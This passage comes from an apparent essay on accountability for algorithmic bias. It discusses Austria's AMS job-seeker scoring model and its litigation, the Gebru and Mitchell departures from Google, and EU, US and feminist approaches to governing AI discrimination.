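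Responsibility shared this widely may leave nobody accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computing suffers from a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that no one answers for it. Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that people who had a duty to act last year and did nothing are at fault now, and that refusing to blame them lets them put the duty off for ever.

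Young accepted that people who do nothing can be criticised, but she reserved the liability model for actual wrongdoers. This is reasonable for shoppers with little influence, but too lenient towards a bank or government agency that knows about a problem and has the power to fix it. Shared duties of this kind need an institution that can turn them into specific tasks with deadlines.

### The Austrian employment service

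Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021. According to the Higher Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the inputs were age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. The model left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing.

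It sorted people into three groups by their job prospects. Those with at least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within seven months had high prospects. Those with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years had low prospects. Everyone else was in the middle group, and the agency planned to spend the most on them because it thought help would make the most difference there.

As Fahimi and colleagues note, being female, having care duties and lacking EU citizenship all counted against a person. The model's builders published the weights of one version in 2018. They were −0.14 for women, −0.15 for care duties, which the model counted only for women, and −0.05 for citizens of countries outside the EU. If L is the sum of a person's weights, the estimated chance of work is

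1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The table applies these weights to two invented men and to women who are otherwise identical to them. The agency used a separate version of the model for the lower threshold, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.

| | Near the 66% threshold | Near the 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian man | 66.8% (high) | 28.0% (middle) |
| Austrian woman | 63.6% (middle) | 25.3% (middle) |
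| Austrian woman with care duties | 60.1% (middle) | 22.5% (low) |
| Woman with care duties and no EU citizenship | 58.9% (middle) | 21.7% (low) |

The same negative weight can therefore help a woman near the upper threshold by moving her into the group that gets the most support, and harm a mother near the lower threshold by pushing her out of that group.

The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, argued in its defence that the weights described how employers behave, and that recognising women's poorer prospects would direct help to them. The agency also had a standing target for women's share of its budget to exceed their share of the unemployed. Advisers would interview every job seeker and make the final decision. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf says the aim was to provide help faster and get more people into work.

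Critics replied that the state would add to discrimination by employers. Doris Allhutter and colleagues, who studied the system's documents in 2020, argued that it served a policy of saving money and presented statistics about groups as facts about individuals. A woman whose partner looked after the children would still lose points for care duties if the agency had registered those duties as hers. An adviser could correct this only by questioning a number that looked objective.

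Accounts differ on how much people in the low group stood to lose. Fahimi and colleagues write that only the middle group received support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on a later judgment, reports that the low group kept access to 90 to 95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. The second account is more credible because it is based on evidence a court examined. But someone who has been out of work for years may need that training more than the other measures.

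### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system, effective the following January unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then. Its two main reasons were that no law specifically allowed the agency to profile job seekers, and that the scores might amount to automated decisions, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation generally forbids. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and the authority thought that some might simply adopt the score.

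The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that employment law already let the agency use these data to assess people's prospects, whether an adviser or a formula did the weighing. If advisers later copied the scores without thinking, they would be failing to follow the rules, but that would not make the system itself unlawful.

In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. Formal human approval was therefore not enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency that the law stated clearly enough which data it could process and why, according to a headnote to the ruling on gesetzefinden.at (2023). But the lower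 court had never established how much the score determined, so it had to hear the case again.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency a second time. PPC Land reports that the judges relied on the agency's safeguards. Advisers were trained, could ask for an explanation of a score and had to depart from it when they disagreed, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The judges found no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive.

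The system had never been in compulsory use nationwide, so this finding depended largely on instructions and plans. Experience in Poland gives some reason to doubt it. Officials there used a comparable system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and they changed the computer's choice in only 0.58% of cases. Busy officials probably rarely questioned the profiles, though the low figure could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right. Poland abandoned its system in 2019.

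Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. Its outcome would make little practical difference. VOL.AT reports that the agency had to delete its work in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested, and Kopf has said that the agency will not revive the project.

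The litigation was about data protection, so it did not settle whether a public agency may count being female against someone who needs its help. It also could not hold everyone who contributed to the result responsible, because the authority had power only over the agency and could only let it process the data or stop it. Under Suchman's approach, the builders would answer for counting care duties only for women, and the managers for deciding what people would lose by scoring low. Young's approach would add the employers who hire fewer mothers and the politicians who set the agency's budget.

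### Two departures from Google

Located accountability requires people inside an organisation to speak up about their part in its work, which is hard if they may lose their jobs. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. They worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others to write "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned that large language models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can check, and mislead readers with fluent writing.

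In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not tell her. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her message to the group. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

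Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, said that the authors had submitted the paper for approval one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Other employees replied that late submissions were common and that internal reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not missing research. Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked some researchers to strike a positive tone. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter of protest. The FAccT conference published the paper in March 2021.

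Mitchell used a program to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had copied confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

Google had hired the two women to examine technology like its own, but on Gebru's account its managers could block their conclusions without telling them who had objected. Outsiders cannot judge every disputed detail. Employers have good reasons to review research that carries their name, but they could avoid this problem by naming the reviewers, giving written reasons and letting researchers appeal to someone outside the product's management.

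Insiders have gained more legal protection since then. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the EU AI Act, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. These laws might not have helped here, because "Stochastic Parrots" did not accuse Google of breaking a law, and bias in a language model is not a catastrophic risk as the Californian law defines it.

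### European rules on bias

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives separate duties to the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Dividing responsibility this way is closer to Suchman's idea than looking for one culprit. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary for this purpose. Public bodies, lenders and some other deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

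The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A provider could therefore meet the duty with equalized odds, calibration or another test, and a regulator would have to decide whether the choice was appropriate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment adopted that year moved the date to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Its supporters pointed out that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Companies benefit from the extra time, while job applicants and borrowers must rely on older equality and data protection laws until the duties apply.

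Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of biometric data to infer a person's race or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Software that infers gender from a face, which Keyes wanted engineers to abandon, counts as high-risk but remains legal. The 2026 amendment also banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

A model like the Austrian one would probably be high-risk if it determined who could use a public service. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression fall outside the Act's definition of AI. An agency could avoid the Act's duties by using a simpler model, even if the effect on job seekers was the same. Kopf said that anyone building the tool today would probably use AI instead.

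The rules on compensation also have a gap. A new European law on defective products, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers injury and property damage but not discrimination by itself. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model will still have to sue under equality law and find enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

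### US policy on disparate impact and ideology

American civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of race or sex. In disparate impact, a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the job requires the rule. Disparate impact matters especially for algorithms because a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. It is also the closest that American law comes to Young's concept of structural injustice.

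In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. The order argued that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race and sex to avoid lawsuits, and that this is itself unequal treatment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

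Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the president cannot repeal a statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs is suing its maker, and in 2025 a judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. But a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software treated everyone else. A federal agency can demand the records that show this, so its withdrawal removes the investigator best placed to find a pattern.

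The administration's worry about quotas has some basis, since an employer who fears a lawsuit could adjust scores until the percentages matched. But the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex already rules out much of this. Ending enforcement also protects employers whose tests predict nothing useful.

A second order, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it describes as distorting AI. Federal buyers could therefore treat the central ideas of Black feminist scholarship as defects in a product. The order does not stop companies from selling other models to the public, or researchers from testing models on subgroups.

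The order also allows developers to build in a partisan or ideological judgement if users can readily find out about it, for example from a published system prompt. Some feminists might welcome this rule, which resembles the disclosure of positionality that Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss. However, the order treats neutrality as the normal condition of a model and a standpoint as an addition, whereas Murray-Rust and colleagues hold that every model has a standpoint.

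### What feminist organisations ask governments to do

Feminist campaigners have become less willing to trust companies to assess themselves. The A+ Alliance called for stronger legal oversight in its *Feminist AI • Declaration* (2021), but the declaration's algorithmic impact assessment was a self-assessment. The alliance also called for equal numbers of women in design teams, and for "affirmative action for algorithms" when public bodies distribute subsidies or scholarships.

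The Gender in Digital Coalition, an international network founded in 2023, argued in a submission to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance that voluntary commitments had failed to protect women. It called for binding due diligence, a gender impact assessment before any system goes into use, and a moratorium on systems that violate human rights. It also wanted governance to cover the women who label data, moderate content and assemble electronics, mostly in insecure jobs in poorer countries.

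The coalition published its *Feminist guiding principles and commitments for global AI governance* (2026) on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Gender in Digital Coalition's *Measuring what matters* (2026) lists the topics the principles cover, including precaution before deployment, data sovereignty, algorithmic bias and gender-based violence committed using technology. The recommendations include independent oversight, public audits, and human rights assessments before and after deployment.

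The table compares the main demands with the law in the EU and at federal level in the United States.

| Demand | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Check for bias before use | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No general duty |
| Assess effects on women separately | Not required | Not required |
| Ban tools for making sexual deepfakes | Banned | Publishing the images is a crime, but the tools are not banned |
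| Compensate people for discrimination | Possible under equality law | Possible in court, with little help from federal agencies on disparate impact |
| Give affected groups a say in design | Encouraged | Not required |
| Give communities control of their data | Not required | Not required |

Legislators have been most willing to act on sexual images, where the victim and the wrongdoer are easy to identify. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the law is unsettled even here, and *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI won a court ruling against a Minnesota law on "nudification" apps. Demands to share power have made the least progress, because legislators can't meet them by banning a single act.

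The law can require a separate gender assessment. Canada requires federal departments to analyse effects by gender and other aspects of identity before they use automated decision systems above the lowest level of impact. This requirement binds only the government. Like any assessment, it could become a form that officials fill in after making up their minds, unless someone has the power to reject it.

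### How many countries act on gender

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) examined government policy in 135 countries for the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that 55 had a law, policy or strategy addressing gender and AI. Since the first edition in 2024, 29 countries had begun to address the issue. Only 24 of the 55, or 18% of all countries examined, showed any evidence of putting their measures into practice. Few offered a developed way for people to complain about gender discrimination by an AI system and obtain a remedy.

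These figures combine very different measures. Chile has a national policy that promotes bias assessments, while Australia has made it a crime to transmit sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. The researchers relied on public evidence, so the figures leave out government action that was never published but include modest projects that were. The data end in September 2025.

The Index's foreword attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition to the EU AI Act. Many of those protections belong to the high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed, so people will wait longer to benefit from them. Only 18% of the countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, and without disclosure a job seeker may never learn that there is a score to contest.

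The coalition wants governments to measure their progress, for example by reporting what share of AI systems in public services had an impact assessment with a separate section on gender. It notes that a draft United Nations plan for implementing digital commitments did not contain the word "gender". The Graduate Institute Gender Centre's *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warns that gender can also be included superficially. At the Dialogue, which had more than 4,200 registered participants, gender reached the main stage mostly as statistics about deepfakes, while a side event on gender and AI drew people who already agreed with one another. Similarly, a government could report that it had assessed every system without having changed any of them. The coalition's indicator would be harder to satisfy with paperwork if governments also had to report how many systems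 they altered or withdrew as a result.
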